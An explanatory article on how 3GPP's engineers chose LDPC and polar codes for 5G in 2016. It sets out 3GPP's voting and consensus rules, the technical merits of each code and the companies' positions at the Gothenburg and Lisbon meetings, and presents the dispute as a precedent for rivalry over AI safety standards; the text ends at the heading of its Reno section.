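# The 5G standards disputes at 3GPP as a precedent for rivalry over AI standards

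## How are mobile phone standards made, and what is at stake?

Companies jointly write the technical specifications for mobile networks through the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). In 2016 its radio engineers divided error correction in 5G, the fifth generation of those networks, between two methods, one supported by Qualcomm, Samsung and many other firms and the other by the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Western politicians and analysts later cited the decision, along with Huawei's growing presence in 3GPP, as evidence that China was capturing technical standards. The case is an obvious precedent for rivalry over AI safety standards, the agreed documents on how to assess, limit or manage the risks of AI systems. How far the precedent holds depends in part on what a mobile phone standard does and how companies agree on one.

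A technical standard is a detailed specification for building technology so that it performs well enough and connects to other products. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) gives the example of shipping containers. Manufacturers build them to common dimensions, so ports and ships around the world can lift and stack them. Countries never agreed on a standard for power sockets, so travellers carry adapters.

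A phone and a base station can communicate only if they use the same frequencies, timing, form of radio wave and channel code, which adds redundancy to data so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. If the phone used a different code, the base station would pick up its signal but could not turn it back into data. A common specification lets equipment from different companies work together, even if those companies have never dealt with each other. GSA's *5G-Ecosystem* (2025), a catalogue by an association of mobile suppliers, covers 4,058 announced 5G devices from 330 manufacturers.

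Most international standards are voluntary, and Sheehan and Feldgoise argue that an industry will usually ignore a bad one. In mobile networks, a single firm has far less freedom to do this than the industry as a whole. A manufacturer that dropped a part of the 5G radio specification it disliked would lose connection to existing 5G networks. By the end of 2025, 399 operators ran these networks in 153 countries and territories, according to *全球5G标准必要专利及标准提案研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a survey of 5G patents by CAICT, a Chinese state research institute.

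### From rival networks to one specification

Early mobile networks had no common standard. NTT opened a network in Japan in 1979, Ameritech opened one in Chicago in 1983, and companies elsewhere followed with their own specifications (Rowshan, Qiu and colleagues, 2024, *Channel Coding Toward 6G*). Europe's standards institute, ETSI, then developed GSM, a digital second-generation system that went into service in Finland in 1991. In December 1998, standards bodies from several regions formed 3GPP to develop a third generation based on GSM.

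3GPP had a competitor in 3GPP2, a separate partnership that wrote CDMA2000, the 3G successor to a system used mainly in the United States, and remained active until 2013. China also developed its own 3G technology, TD-SCDMA, to make its companies less dependent on foreign technology. The industry later converged. By its own account, 3GPP became the focal point for the vast majority of mobile systems with LTE, or 4G, and with 5G, for which it wrote a single global standard.

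This may not last. In a joint statement, 3GPP (2023) announced that all seven of its partner organisations, including the Chinese and American ones, would develop 6G there. But in October 2026, Tomás (2026) reported an analyst's warning that disputes over spectrum and network architecture could still fragment 6G standards.

### The structure of 3GPP

3GPP is a collaboration without legal personality among seven standards bodies: ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, TSDSI in India, TTA in South Korea, and ARIB and TTC in Japan (3GPP, 2026). A company joins one of the seven and takes part in 3GPP through it. Membership grew from 566 in 2016 to 849 in September 2023, when 470 members had joined through ETSI, 178 through CCSA and 64 through ATIS (Cano Soveri, 2023).

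The standards body through which a member joins 3GPP is a poor guide to the member's nationality. A 3GPP voting list (2021) includes the American operator AT&T twice, once through ATIS and once, via a Belgian subsidiary, through ETSI. The Australian Attorney-General's Department is also listed through ETSI. Ministries and regulators can join as ordinary members.

Three technical specification groups do 3GPP's technical work. One covers the radio access network (RAN), one covers services and overall architecture (SA), and one covers the core network and terminals (CT). Each has several working groups, including RAN1, the RAN group for the physical radio layer, which chose the 5G codes. The working groups meet between the quarterly plenaries of their parent groups, and the meetings are large. Over 1,900 experts in 16 working groups attended one week of sessions in Maastricht in August 2024,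 according to 3GPP's *Mobile News*. A Project Co-ordination Group oversees all the groups, hears appeals and amends the rules. Each partner organisation has one vote there, so China's has one of the seven votes.

3GPP publishes its specifications in numbered releases, one every 15 to 24 months. Release 15 was the first for 5G. Once a release is "frozen", companies can build to it and members may only correct errors. Release 19 was frozen in December 2025. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets the broad targets for each generation. It issued its requirements for 5G in 2015, and 3GPP then worked out how to meet them.

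### From a contribution to a specification

A proposal starts as a contribution, a document that a member submits to a meeting. It may contain a full design or a small edit. Cano Soveri advises newcomers that they need written proposals to get attention. A new line of work, called a work item, needs at least four supporting members, including the company that proposes it, and 3GPP expects them to keep contributing until the work is done. The specification group then has to approve the item.

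In the working group, delegates present their contributions and argue over them. If a company's idea meets resistance, the company revises it and submits a new document under a new number. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe the process as "often mind-numbingly technical" and say it usually takes eighteen months to three years or more across standards bodies. They add that whoever writes the early drafts often has an outsized effect on the final text. That favours companies that can afford many engineers and start early.

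The channel codes for 6G are going through these steps now. 3GPP began its technical study of 6G in mid-2025. By December 2025, the working group had almost confirmed the core of the channel coding and was examining extensions to the two kinds of code that 5G uses, according to *3GPP completes Release 19, while progress begins on 6G work* by Lipford, an engineer at the US public-safety network authority. Ericsson, a Swedish equipment maker with a stake in the result, reports in *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* that 3GPP agreed at its Singapore plenaries in June 2026 to largely reuse the 5G codes, with some enhancements. The study produces only a technical report. The binding text comes in Release 21, which is due for its final freeze in March 2029, according to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21*. Ericsson expects the first commercial systems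 in 2030.

Once a specification is stable, members must submit a change request to alter it, and the specification group must approve the request. The seven partners then turn the text into regional or national standards, and 3GPP urges them not to change the technical content. UKTIN's *Background and Scope* explains that in Europe, 3GPP specifications simply become ETSI standards.

### Consensus and votes

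Groups in 3GPP try to decide everything by consensus, which 3GPP defines as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of those concerned. This does not require unanimity, and Cano Soveri sums it up as nobody saying no. A show of hands may help a chair find out where a group stands, but it has no formal force.

If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. When the choice is between two options, the chair must hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each. If 100 members split 60 to 40 between method A and method B, both methods fail and the group has to resume discussions. Any camp with 30% of the votes can therefore block its rivals, so compromise is often the only way to reach a decision before a release deadline.

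The group can also take a middle course, called a working agreement. When a large majority faces a small minority that will not give in, the chair can declare the majority's approach a tentative decision, and work continues on that basis. Any member may challenge the agreement up to seven days before the next suitable meeting, which forces a formal vote. If fewer than 71% support the agreement, the group must undo every change it made based on it.

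Formal votes on technical matters are rare. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* covers ballots from March 2021 to May 2025, and almost all of them were elections of chairs and vice-chairs. Only 17 concerned technical questions or working agreements, and none of those is labelled as a radio group's vote. The low count doesn't prove that delegates agree, since those who can see whether they hold a blocking minority may settle without a vote.

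Each member has one vote. It gains the right to use it at the second ordinary face-to-face meeting of a group that it attends, provided it has not missed three in a row in between. It loses the right after three consecutive absences, or after two if one of the missed meetings was electronic. Both AT&T members on the 2021 list had attended four of six recent meetings and could vote, while a Shanghai subsidiary of the computer maker Asustek had attended none and could not. A vote needs a quorum of 30% of eligible members, and a member may carry proxies for up to five others.

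It also shows a weakness in the *one member, one vote* rule, because a firm with many subsidiaries can register each of them as a member. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, states that partnerships of this type typically allocate votes by size and financial contribution. 3GPP's rules do not weight votes this way in its technical groups, but multiple memberships could have a similar effect. 3GPP added a cap to its rules in February 2024, after RAN1 had chosen the 5G codes. A corporate group may now cast at most 16 votes in a ballot, and at most 8 through any one partner organisation.

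### What a chair can and cannot do

The chair of a working group judges whether consensus exists, decides whether to call a vote, words the question and picks the order of the options. The chair can also declare a working agreement. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* adds that in some standards bodies chairs can delay or stall a discussion. Chairs are usually employees of companies with an interest in the outcome, and in 3GPP a candidate needs a letter of support from the member they represent.

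A chair cannot push a contested proposal through alone. The rules require chairs to be impartial, and a member who doubts a chair's impartiality can have an objection minuted and take the matter to the Project Co-ordination Group. That group can also overturn a chair's ruling on a vote, but the ruling stands until it does. Members elect chairs by secret ballot for two years, normally for no more than two terms in a row if someone else wants the post. If 30% of a group's members ask for it, the group votes on dismissing the chair, again with a 71% threshold. Since 2025, companies based in the same partner's territory have been limited to two of a working group's three leadership posts, and to one for the four years after a four-year spell with two, unless nobody else stands.

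### Patents and a head start

Companies spend this much effort on standards because a standard can make a patent far more valuable. Engineers can normally design around a rival's patent, but once 3GPP has written the patented method into a specification, every manufacturer implementing the standard must use it, and the owner can charge them royalties. Such a patent is called standard-essential. A hypothetical royalty of ten cents on each of a billion phones would bring in 100 million dollars. CAICT describes patent disputes spreading beyond phones to cars and other industries.

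3GPP puts some limits on this. Members should declare early any patent they believe to be essential, "or potentially essential", and the partner organisations should encourage them to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Patent owners make these declarations themselves, and the working procedures include no step for checking them, so a count of declared patents measures what companies claim, which may be much more than a court would uphold.

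The other reward is time, because the company that developed the winning method has already simulated it and may have started on the chips, while its competitors have to catch up or abandon other work. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that both advantages add up for countries whose companies own a large share of the patented technology in a standard. A contest between firms over royalties can therefore become a matter of national policy, even if every delegate is thinking about their employer's interests.

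### Companies, national committees and governments

The phrase "China's votes" means quite different things in different standards bodies, though arguments about those votes often overlook this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards for everything from sewing needles to autonomous vehicles, consist of national committees. Each committee works out a position, mainly among domestic industry, and has one vote. In the ITU, the members that matter most are states, and ministries and government agencies take part directly. Companies can also join the ITU's technical work, but a national position there is the government's position.

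Two other well-known standards bodies rely on individuals. The standards association of the IEEE, an engineers' society, produces the Wi-Fi specifications and gives individual professionals a large role, though some represent their employers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains internet protocols, has no formal membership and expects participants to speak for themselves.

3GPP belongs to none of these types. Votes in its technical groups belong to several hundred individual members rather than to countries, and many of those members compete in the same home market. A government can instruct its own delegation at the ITU, but to get the same result in RAN1 it would have to get dozens of companies to vote the same way, including some that stood to pay royalties to the winner.

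## Which error-correcting codes competed for 5G, and how good were they?

Turbo codes, low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes and polar codes competed for 5G in 2016. Each had an advantage in some conditions because of how it adds redundancy and how the receiver uses that redundancy, so a company could have had engineering reasons to oppose any of them.

### Redundancy and Shannon's limit

The simplest channel code repeats every bit. If noise flips one bit in ten and the sender transmits each bit three times, a receiver that takes the majority value is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but two thirds of the transmission carries nothing new. The code rate, which is the share of transmitted bits that carry the message, is 1/3 here.

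Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that much better codes exist. Every noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which it can carry information. As Austin explains in *Transmitting Data with Polar Codes*, some code can make errors as rare as one likes at rates below capacity, but no code can do so above it. For example, if a channel erases half of its bits at random and the receiver knows which ones are missing, its capacity is 1/2, so 1,000 transmitted bits can carry almost 500 bits of message.

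Shannon's proof does not show how to construct such a code, and a phone also has to decode it within a fraction of a millisecond on a small battery. Codes come closest to the limit when they spread the redundancy over a long block of bits. Short blocks always need proportionally more redundancy, and a code that works well on long blocks may do poorly on short ones.

Engineers compare codes by the signal strength, relative to the noise, that each needs to reach a given error rate, and they state the difference in decibels (dB). A code that is better by 1 dB reaches the same error rate with about a fifth less transmission power, and one that is better by 3 dB needs half the power.

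### Turbo codes

A turbo encoder sends the message along with two sets of check bits. It computes one set from the message in its original order and the other from a shuffled copy. The receiver has a decoder for each set. One decoder estimates how likely each message bit is to be 0 or 1, and the other starts from these estimates and improves them using its own check bits. They pass estimates back and forth, typically for six to eight rounds. Shuffling helps because bits that are neighbours in one order are far apart in the other, so one decoder may easily resolve a stretch that the other cannot.

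3G and 4G networks used turbo codes for data. These codes are very adaptable, because the transmitter can raise the code rate by leaving out some check bits, and the same decoder still works. High speed is harder to achieve, because each decoder has to run through its section of the message forwards and then backwards in every round.

### LDPC codes

The American engineer Robert Gallager invented LDPC codes in the early 1960s, when hardware could not yet decode them efficiently. They attracted little attention until the 1990s, when the success of turbo codes revived interest in iterative decoding, according to *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (Sy, 2025). By 2016, Wi-Fi and digital television were using LDPC codes.

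An LDPC code consists of parity checks, rules which require certain groups of bits to contain an even number of ones. "Low density" means that each check covers only a few bits of the block. Sy gives a miniature example with eight bits and four checks. The sequence 10101001 satisfies all four:

| Check | Bits it covers | Their values in 10101001 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 5, 8 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
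| C | 3, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| D | 1, 4, 5, 7 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

Suppose the channel erases bits 2, 3 and 7. Check A is missing only bit 2, which must be 0 to keep the number of ones even. Check D is missing only bit 7, which must also be 0. Checks B and C could not be used at first because each was missing two bits, but now each is missing only bit 3, and either one shows that it is 1. The receiver has recovered the whole block in two rounds.

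Real radio noise makes bits doubtful rather than erasing them, so the decoder works with probabilities. Each check estimates every bit in its group from the other bits in the group. For each bit, the decoder combines the estimates from all its checks with the original radio measurement, and feeds the updated probability back into the checks. It repeats this until every check is satisfied or it reaches a maximum number of iterations. This procedure is called message passing or belief propagation.

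LDPC codes are fast to decode because a chip can process many checks at the same time. The 5G version takes a small template and replaces each entry with a square grid of up to 384 by 384, so the hardware can handle hundreds of similar checks in parallel. One block can hold up to 8,448 message bits. But each decoding iteration moves many values in and out of memory, which takes energy, and a decoder limited to a few iterations leaves errors that more iterations could have corrected.

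### Polar codes

Polar codes are much newer. The Turkish information theorist Erdal Arıkan published them in 2008–2009 and proved that they reach Shannon's capacity for an important class of channels. They turn many identical, mediocre channels into some very good ones and some very bad ones, an effect called polarisation.

For example, suppose the sender wants to transmit two bits, u₁ and u₂, over the channel that erases half its bits. It sends x₁, which is 1 if u₁ and u₂ differ and 0 if they are equal, and x₂, which is the same as u₂. The receiver works out u₁ first, which requires both x₁ and x₂. Both arrive with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so u₁ has an erasure rate of 0.75, worse than the original channel's 0.5.

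The receiver then decodes u₂, assuming it already knows u₁. Either transmission is now enough to recover u₂, because x₂ is u₂ itself and x₁ combined with u₁ also gives u₂. The receiver loses u₂ only if both transmissions are erased, which has a probability of 0.25. In general, a step turns an erasure rate of e into a worse rate of 2e − e² and a better one of e². Their average is still e, so the step redistributes the total capacity without changing it.

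For the second step, the sender takes two of these pairs and applies the same trick again, combining the two worse positions with each other and the two better positions with each other. The rate of 0.75 becomes 0.9375 and 0.5625, and the rate of 0.25 becomes 0.4375 and 0.0625. A third step gives eight positions:

| Transmitted bits | Erasure rate of each position, in decoding order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
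| 2 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.9375, 0.5625, 0.4375, 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.996, 0.879, 0.809, 0.316, 0.684, 0.191, 0.121, 0.004 |

The sender puts data only on the good positions. A message bit in the first of the eight positions would be lost 99.6% of the time, and its loss would also affect later bits, because the receiver needs the earlier bits to work out the later ones. The sender therefore fixes the bits in the bad positions, called frozen bits, at a value the receiver knows in advance, usually 0. In Austin's eight-position example, the sender freezes positions 1, 2, 3 and 5 and puts data on positions 4, 6, 7 and 8, for a code rate of 1/2.

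That short code is still poor, since position 4 fails almost a third of the time. With more steps, nearly all positions have failure rates close to 0 or 1. Arıkan proved that the share of nearly perfect positions approaches the capacity of the original channel, in this case one half. Sending data only on those positions therefore uses almost all of the capacity with hardly any errors, since the frozen positions could have carried almost nothing.

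Arıkan's decoder, called successive cancellation, decides the bits one at a time in order. On a noisy channel it can get an early bit wrong, and it cannot go back to correct the error, which then causes mistakes in later bits. At the block lengths that phones use, polar codes with this decoder did worse than turbo and LDPC codes.

In 2011, Tal and Vardy proposed a remedy called list decoding. At each data bit, the decoder keeps both possibilities, so the number of candidate messages doubles until it reaches a limit, the list size. With a list size of 4, the decoder has four candidates after two data bits. The third makes eight, and the decoder drops the four least likely. The sender also adds a checksum, a few bits computed from the whole message. At the end, the decoder picks the most likely candidate whose checksum is correct. This made polar codes very strong on short blocks. However,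 a list size of 8 takes roughly eight times as much computation as keeping one candidate, plus the work of sorting candidates, and the decoder still works largely bit by bit.

### What RAN1 compared

RAN1 first had to choose a code for mobile broadband data, where 5G aimed for peak speeds of 20 gigabits per second. AccelerComm, a British decoder company, listed the criteria in *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), which it submitted with Ericsson, Orange, LG and others. One is the block error rate, the share of blocks that still contain an error after decoding. The code also has to work across a wide range of message lengths and code rates, since a phone at the edge of coverage needs much more redundancy than one near a base station. Finally, it has to support retransmission, in which the receiver keeps a block it failed to decode and asks for additional check bits instead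 of starting again.

The remaining criteria, which concern hardware, are throughput, delay, decoder speed per square millimetre of chip, and energy used per bit. These conflict with the demand for flexibility, because a circuit that handles every combination of length and rate is larger and slower than one built for a single case. The delay must also be acceptable in the worst case, not just on average.

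The ranking of the codes on these criteria changes with the code rate. An LDPC decoder recovers all transmitted bits, including the check bits, so it does more work for the same message at lower rates, where there are more check bits. For a 1,000-bit message, the formulas in AccelerComm's *On the hardware implementation of channel decoders for short block lengths* (2016) give about 1.3 million elementary operations for an improved turbo code at any rate. For Qualcomm's LDPC design, they give 0.16 million at a rate of 8/9, 1.25 million at 1/2 and 5 million at 1/5. These figures assume 25 iterations for LDPC and 8 for turbo, and they ignore how well each algorithm runs in parallel. Still, they explain how two companies could honestly disagree about whether LDPC decoding takes a lot of computation.

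### What the companies submitted in 2016

At an earlier meeting, RAN1 had noted that all candidates had comparable error rates on large blocks, so Huawei emphasized small ones. In a proposal with several operators in August 2016, it reported that on messages of 80 to 1,000 bits, polar codes were up to 1 dB better than LDPC codes and 0.5 to 1 dB better than turbo codes. The companies noted that the LDPC code in the comparison could not adjust to message lengths one bit at a time. Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes. In a later patent search, reported in *5G NR Coding Schemes* (2022), ABI Research attributed about 23% of the granted patents it found to Huawei.

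For the short messages on the control channel, two groups of companies reported opposite results. Huawei and its co-signatories found that, at equal complexity, polar codes were 1.5 dB better than 4G's convolutional code, a simpler relative of turbo codes. Ericsson, Nokia, LG and others reported that the convolutional code outperformed its competitors on messages of 10 to 100 bits.

The supporters of LDPC argued mainly from the cost of hardware. A proposal led by Qualcomm and Samsung collected the findings of companies that had estimated it:

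| Company | Commercial position | Finding on implementation, August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | Sells phone chips and licenses patents | LDPC better than turbo and polar |
| Intel | Sells chips, then including phone modems | LDPC better than turbo and polar |
| Nokia, with Verizon and Xilinx | Network supplier, operator and chip maker | LDPC better than turbo and polar |
| ZTE | Sells network equipment and phones | LDPC better than turbo and polar |
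| Samsung | Sells phones, chips and network equipment | LDPC better than turbo |
| MediaTek | Sells phone chips | LDPC better than turbo |
| Ericsson | Sells network equipment and licenses patents | LDPC better than turbo if inflexible, comparable if flexible; polar list decoder slightly worse than turbo |

Most of these companies would have to build or buy the decoders, so they had good reason to estimate the costs accurately, but also a reason to prefer a technology their engineers already knew. The table contains only conclusions, and each company had estimated costs for its own designs under its own assumptions. Ericsson's result carries some weight because the company conceded an advantage to LDPC even though it was advocating turbo codes for part of the job.

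Flexibility was the weak point in the case for LDPC. LG calculated that the network that routes values inside a flexible decoder needs twice as many switching elements as one built for a single size. MediaTek replied, in effect, that this hardly mattered because the flexible part took up only 7% of the decoder in its design.

The most detailed attack on polar codes was AccelerComm's *On the maturity of polar decoders* (2016), which surveyed 156 decoder designs from academic publications, 84 for dedicated chips and 72 for programmable ones. Only two papers described decoders faster than 20 gigabits per second, and both used plain successive cancellation, which has weaker error correction. AccelerComm argued that polar codes needed a list size of 32 to match turbo and LDPC codes, but nobody had demonstrated hardware with a list size above 16. The largest list size in a design with any flexibility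 was 4, and that decoder had a fixed block length. AccelerComm proposed that RAN1 drop polar codes altogether.

AccelerComm was promoting an improved turbo code, but its survey was less one-sided than its proposal. The survey compared one leading chip design for each code, in the same generation of chip technology. At a code rate of 1/2, the turbo design processed 153 megabits per second per square millimetre, the polar design 93, and the LDPC design between 62 and 138. At high code rates, the polar design outperformed the turbo design, 167 to 115. The polar decoder used a list size of only 4 and supported just one block length, so this doesn't show that it was ready for 5G. But on chip area alone, the survey gave no strong reason to reject polar codes and keep LDPC.

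Together with Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC, Sony and others, the company then proposed using LDPC and turbo codes side by side. AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) describes a "significant risk" in implementing polar codes. It quotes RAN1's agreed observations that polar codes were "implementable, although there are currently no commercial implementations", and that there were concerns about their area and energy efficiency. RAN1 had also noted concerns that LDPC decoders might struggle to combine peak speed with full flexibility, and that turbo codes did not meet 5G's speed and delay requirements.

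The argument about maturity weakened within weeks. By November, Huawei had presented a polar decoder chip that supported many combinations of message length, code rate and list size. AccelerComm reported that the chip achieved 13.43 gigabits per second per square millimetre in the most favourable setting, and 4.03 for a 1,000-bit message at a rate of 1/8 with a list of 4. AccelerComm objected that several existing turbo designs would beat even the higher figure if scaled to the same chip technology, but this was a calculation, whereas Huawei had shown a working design. For messages of up to 1,024 bits, however, Huawei's chip supported a list of only 4 across all code rates, and a short list sacrifices some of the error correction on which Huawei's case rested.

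### Later comparisons on short blocks

Research since 2016 has mostly confirmed the advantage of polar codes on short blocks. Rowshan and colleagues compared the three codes at message lengths from 100 to 8,000 bits and found polar codes best up to 400 bits. But they took the results from 3GPP reports, so the comparison is not fully independent of the companies. The polar decoder also used a list size of 32, for which AccelerComm had found no hardware.

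Polar codes keep their advantage with a shorter list. Bezner, Cil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Unified Coding Scheme for 6G*, simulated blocks of 256 transmitted bits at a rate of 1/2. With a list of 8, the 5G polar code made fewer errors than the 5G LDPC code with 8 iterations, which the researchers considered roughly comparable in complexity. With plain successive cancellation, a polar code did worse than LDPC, so the advantage comes from the improved decoder.

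Hardware studies on short blocks contradict the most pessimistic claims of 2016. *On Error-Correction Performance and Implementation of Polar Code List Decoders for 5G* (2017) compared decoder designs for short blocks with low code rates, which are typical of control messages. Some polar list decoders occupied up to 17.1 times less chip area than LDPC decoders and used up to 26 times less energy. These are the largest differences among the designs and a poor guide to how a typical pair would compare, but they favor polar codes, contrary to AccelerComm's warning.

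### Later comparisons on long blocks

The evidence for LDPC on long blocks is also strong. In the comparison by Rowshan and colleagues, LDPC codes had lower error rates than polar and turbo codes at every code rate for messages of 4,000 and 8,000 bits, and the gap grew with message length.

In *Comparison of Polar Decoders with Existing Low-Density Parity-Check and Turbo Decoders* (2017), Balatsoukas-Stimming, Giard and Burg of the Swiss university EPFL tuned polar decoders to come close to the error rates of the codes in Wi-Fi, Ethernet and 4G, then compared the hardware. Polar decoders that could match the older codes' error rates were usually less efficient, mainly because they were slow, though their chip area was often reasonable. Huawei helped fund the work, which makes a result unfavourable to polar codes more credible. The researchers did not test the LDPC code that 5G eventually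 used, and they had too little data to compare energy use.

The block length at which LDPC overtakes polar is less certain. Aqil, Mejmaa and colleagues, in *LDPC–Polar Code Comparison under 5G NR* (2026), place it between 1,200 and 1,600 transmitted bits at a code rate of 1/2. In their simulations, polar was 0.75 dB better on blocks of 40 bits, and LDPC was about 1.7 dB better on blocks of 1,600. But they allowed the LDPC decoder only 5 iterations and counted wrong bits rather than failed blocks, which trigger retransmissions. The 5G polar code also has a maximum length of 1,024 bits, beyond which it repeats bits, so the result at 1,600 may reflect this limit in the standard more than a general weakness of polar codes.

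Their crossover is also hard to compare with that of Rowshan and colleagues, who measured length in message bits. At a rate of 1/3, a 1,000-bit message becomes a 3,000-bit block. For messages of that length, Rowshan and colleagues found that polar codes performed worse than LDPC at rates of 1/3 and below, but reported no such deficit at higher rates. Aqil and colleagues found nearly the reverse on blocks of up to 960 bits, where polar codes did better at low rates and worse at 2/3. Around 1,000 bits, the result depends on the decoder settings and the version of each code.

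### Where the evidence leaves room for choice

Even the advantage of LDPC on long blocks depends on how much computation the decoder is allowed. In *Long Polar vs. LDPC Codes under Complexity-Constrained Decoding*, Krieg, Rübenacke and colleagues (2025) decoded long polar codes with simple successive cancellation, without a list, and measured how many iterations LDPC needed to reach the same block error rate of one in a thousand. LDPC needed 5 to 11 iterations and about 10 to 19 times as many operations. For a 4,096-bit message at a rate of 1/2, polar decoding took 16 operations per message bit, compared with 236 for LDPC.

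With more iterations, LDPC again did clearly better, and polar codes could not close the gap because successive cancellation has no further rounds to add. The study also counts only arithmetic operations, but a real chip spends much of its energy moving data, and LDPC's parallel structure makes high speeds easier to reach. Krieg and colleagues used LDPC codes from space and satellite standards, which were not designed for so few iterations. Their result shows that long polar codes deserved more study than they had received, but it doesn't show that RAN1 should have chosen them for data in 2016.

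The 5G version of LDPC is weak when the decoder can run only a few iterations. It never transmits some of the message bits that take part in the most checks, so the decoder has to reconstruct them from the rest. This improves error correction given enough iterations, but slows progress in the early ones. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026) identifies these untransmitted bits as a key limitation and presents redesigned LDPC codes for the higher speeds of 6G. Part of LDPC's apparent weakness therefore comes from 3GPP's design decisions.

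Bezner and colleagues argue that 6G should use one family of codes instead of two, even if it is not the best in every situation, because companies would have only one scheme to develop and maintain and small firms could enter the market more easily. They consider improved versions of both LDPC and polar codes as candidates. LDPC codes would need to perform better on short blocks, and polar codes would need to be longer and faster to decode. Simulations can measure those gaps, but how much error correction to give up for a simpler phone is a commercial judgement, and chip makers, operators and patent owners can reasonably disagree about it.

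## What was decided in 2016, and did national loyalty decide it?

RAN1 chose LDPC for the data channel and polar codes for the control channel over three meetings in 2016, held in Gothenburg in August, Lisbon in October and Reno, Nevada, in November. Between August and November, nearly all the Chinese companies involved moved towards Huawei's position. One of them, the computer maker Lenovo, later cited the good of Chinese industry as a reason. But polar codes also had supporters in Europe, North America, Taiwan and India, and there were far too few Chinese companies to impose a decision under 3GPP's 71% rule. The most likely explanation is a commercial bargain, limited by the engineering evidence.

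### Gothenburg: Chinese companies in every camp

RAN1 members show support for an idea by co-signing short proposals called way forwards. Five of these, all of which appear in the document list that 3GPP (2016) published for Gothenburg, defined the contest:

| Proposal, August 2016 | Main supporters |
|---|---|
| LDPC for data (R1-167999) | Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia, Intel, MediaTek, InterDigital, Sony, Verizon, KT, KDDI, Reliance Jio, ZTE, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Potevio, Xinwei |
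| Polar as a candidate for every 5G use (R1-168040) | Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, China Mobile, China Unicom, Spreadtrum, Deutsche Telekom, Telecom Italia, Vodafone |
| Turbo for data at lower speeds (R1-168164) | LG, Ericsson, CATT, NEC, Orange |
| Polar for control (R1-168042) | The supporters of R1-168040, plus MediaTek and InterDigital |
| 4G's convolutional code for control (R1-168170) | Ericsson, Nokia, LG, NEC, Orange |

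Chinese companies backed all three candidate codes for the data channel. ZTE, Huawei's main domestic competitor, signed for LDPC, as did the phone makers Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom signed for polar codes, which Huawei supported, and CATT, a research institute in the state-owned Datang group, signed for turbo codes. Three of Europe's largest operators also sided with Huawei.

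MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip maker, and InterDigital, an American company that earns its money largely from patent licensing, supported LDPC for data and polar codes for control. RAN1 adopted this combination three months later.

However, a signature is weaker evidence than a vote. Orange's name is on both of Huawei's proposals in the official list, but the company did not support the one on candidates. In the same week, it also signed the competing proposals for turbo and convolutional codes.

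RAN1 considered 41 coding documents in Gothenburg and did not get to another 56. In notes that AccelerComm and its partners quoted at the next meeting, the chairman postponed the choice of a data code to Lisbon and asked companies for further details, "especially focusing on LDPC (in view of the situation in this meeting)". LDPC was therefore already ahead in August, when Qualcomm proposed that RAN1 choose it for data and Huawei asked only that polar codes remain under consideration.

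### Lisbon: LDPC for large blocks

Two days before the Lisbon meeting, Huawei (2016) announced a "breakthrough" in a field trial of polar codes. It had tested them at very high radio frequencies, with stationary and moving equipment and short and long packets. Earlier that year, the company had run 5G trials under the IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group, which the Chinese government had set up to coordinate the country's 5G research.

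In Lisbon, companies regrouped around four proposals for the data channel:

| Proposal, October 2016 | Names | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| LDPC alone (R1-1610767) | 29 | Samsung, Qualcomm, Nokia, Intel, Verizon, SK Telecom, Sony, Lenovo and its subsidiary Motorola Mobility |
| LDPC and turbo (R1-1610604) | 8 | AccelerComm, Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC, Sony |
| LDPC for large blocks, polar for small ones (R1-1610607) | 33 | ZTE, Huawei, China Unicom, China Telecom, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, MediaTek, InterDigital, Deutsche Telekom, Bell, Telus, Etisalat, Reliance Jio |
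| Polar (R1-1610668) | 28 | Huawei and 26 other names from the row above, plus CATT |

The lists of signatories overlap heavily. Reliance Jio and four other Indian organisations signed proposals both for LDPC alone and for LDPC with polar codes, and Sony signed both for LDPC alone and for LDPC with turbo codes. Almost everyone who signed Huawei's polar proposal also signed the one that used LDPC for large blocks. When RAN1 discussed how many codes the data channel should have, the meeting notes listed only Huawei as supporting polar codes alone. Its 27 co-signatories evidently wanted polar codes in the standard but did not insist on them as the only code.

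The three proposals that included LDPC had 64 different signatories. Of these, 52% signed the proposal for LDPC with polar and 45% signed the one for LDPC alone, with companies that signed both counted in each figure. If these had been votes, neither proposal would have come near the 71% needed. But all three proposals gave LDPC at least part of the data channel, and RAN1 could adopt that point of agreement.

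The agreement came at around 3 a.m., according to Lenovo vice president Huang Ying, whose account is summarised in China Policy's *global 5G standards*. LDPC would be used for all data blocks above a certain size, X. In Reno, RAN1 would set X between 128 and 1,024 bits and choose LDPC, polar or turbo codes for smaller blocks. The control channel needed more study.

RAN1 had also committed to agreeing on the technical observations behind its choice, which was hard even when both sides used the same evidence. The blogger 阿米尔C's post about Huawei's polar proposals, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容* (2016), reproduces Huawei's summary paper, which cites a Qualcomm contribution for the claim that LDPC could not practically adjust to message lengths one bit at a time. A competing summary led by Samsung cites the same contribution for the claim that LDPC was flexible in length. Both claims could be true, since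 a code can cover a wide range of lengths in steps without fitting each one exactly, but RAN1 still had to decide how much flexibility a phone needed.

### Reno: data for LDPC, control for polar

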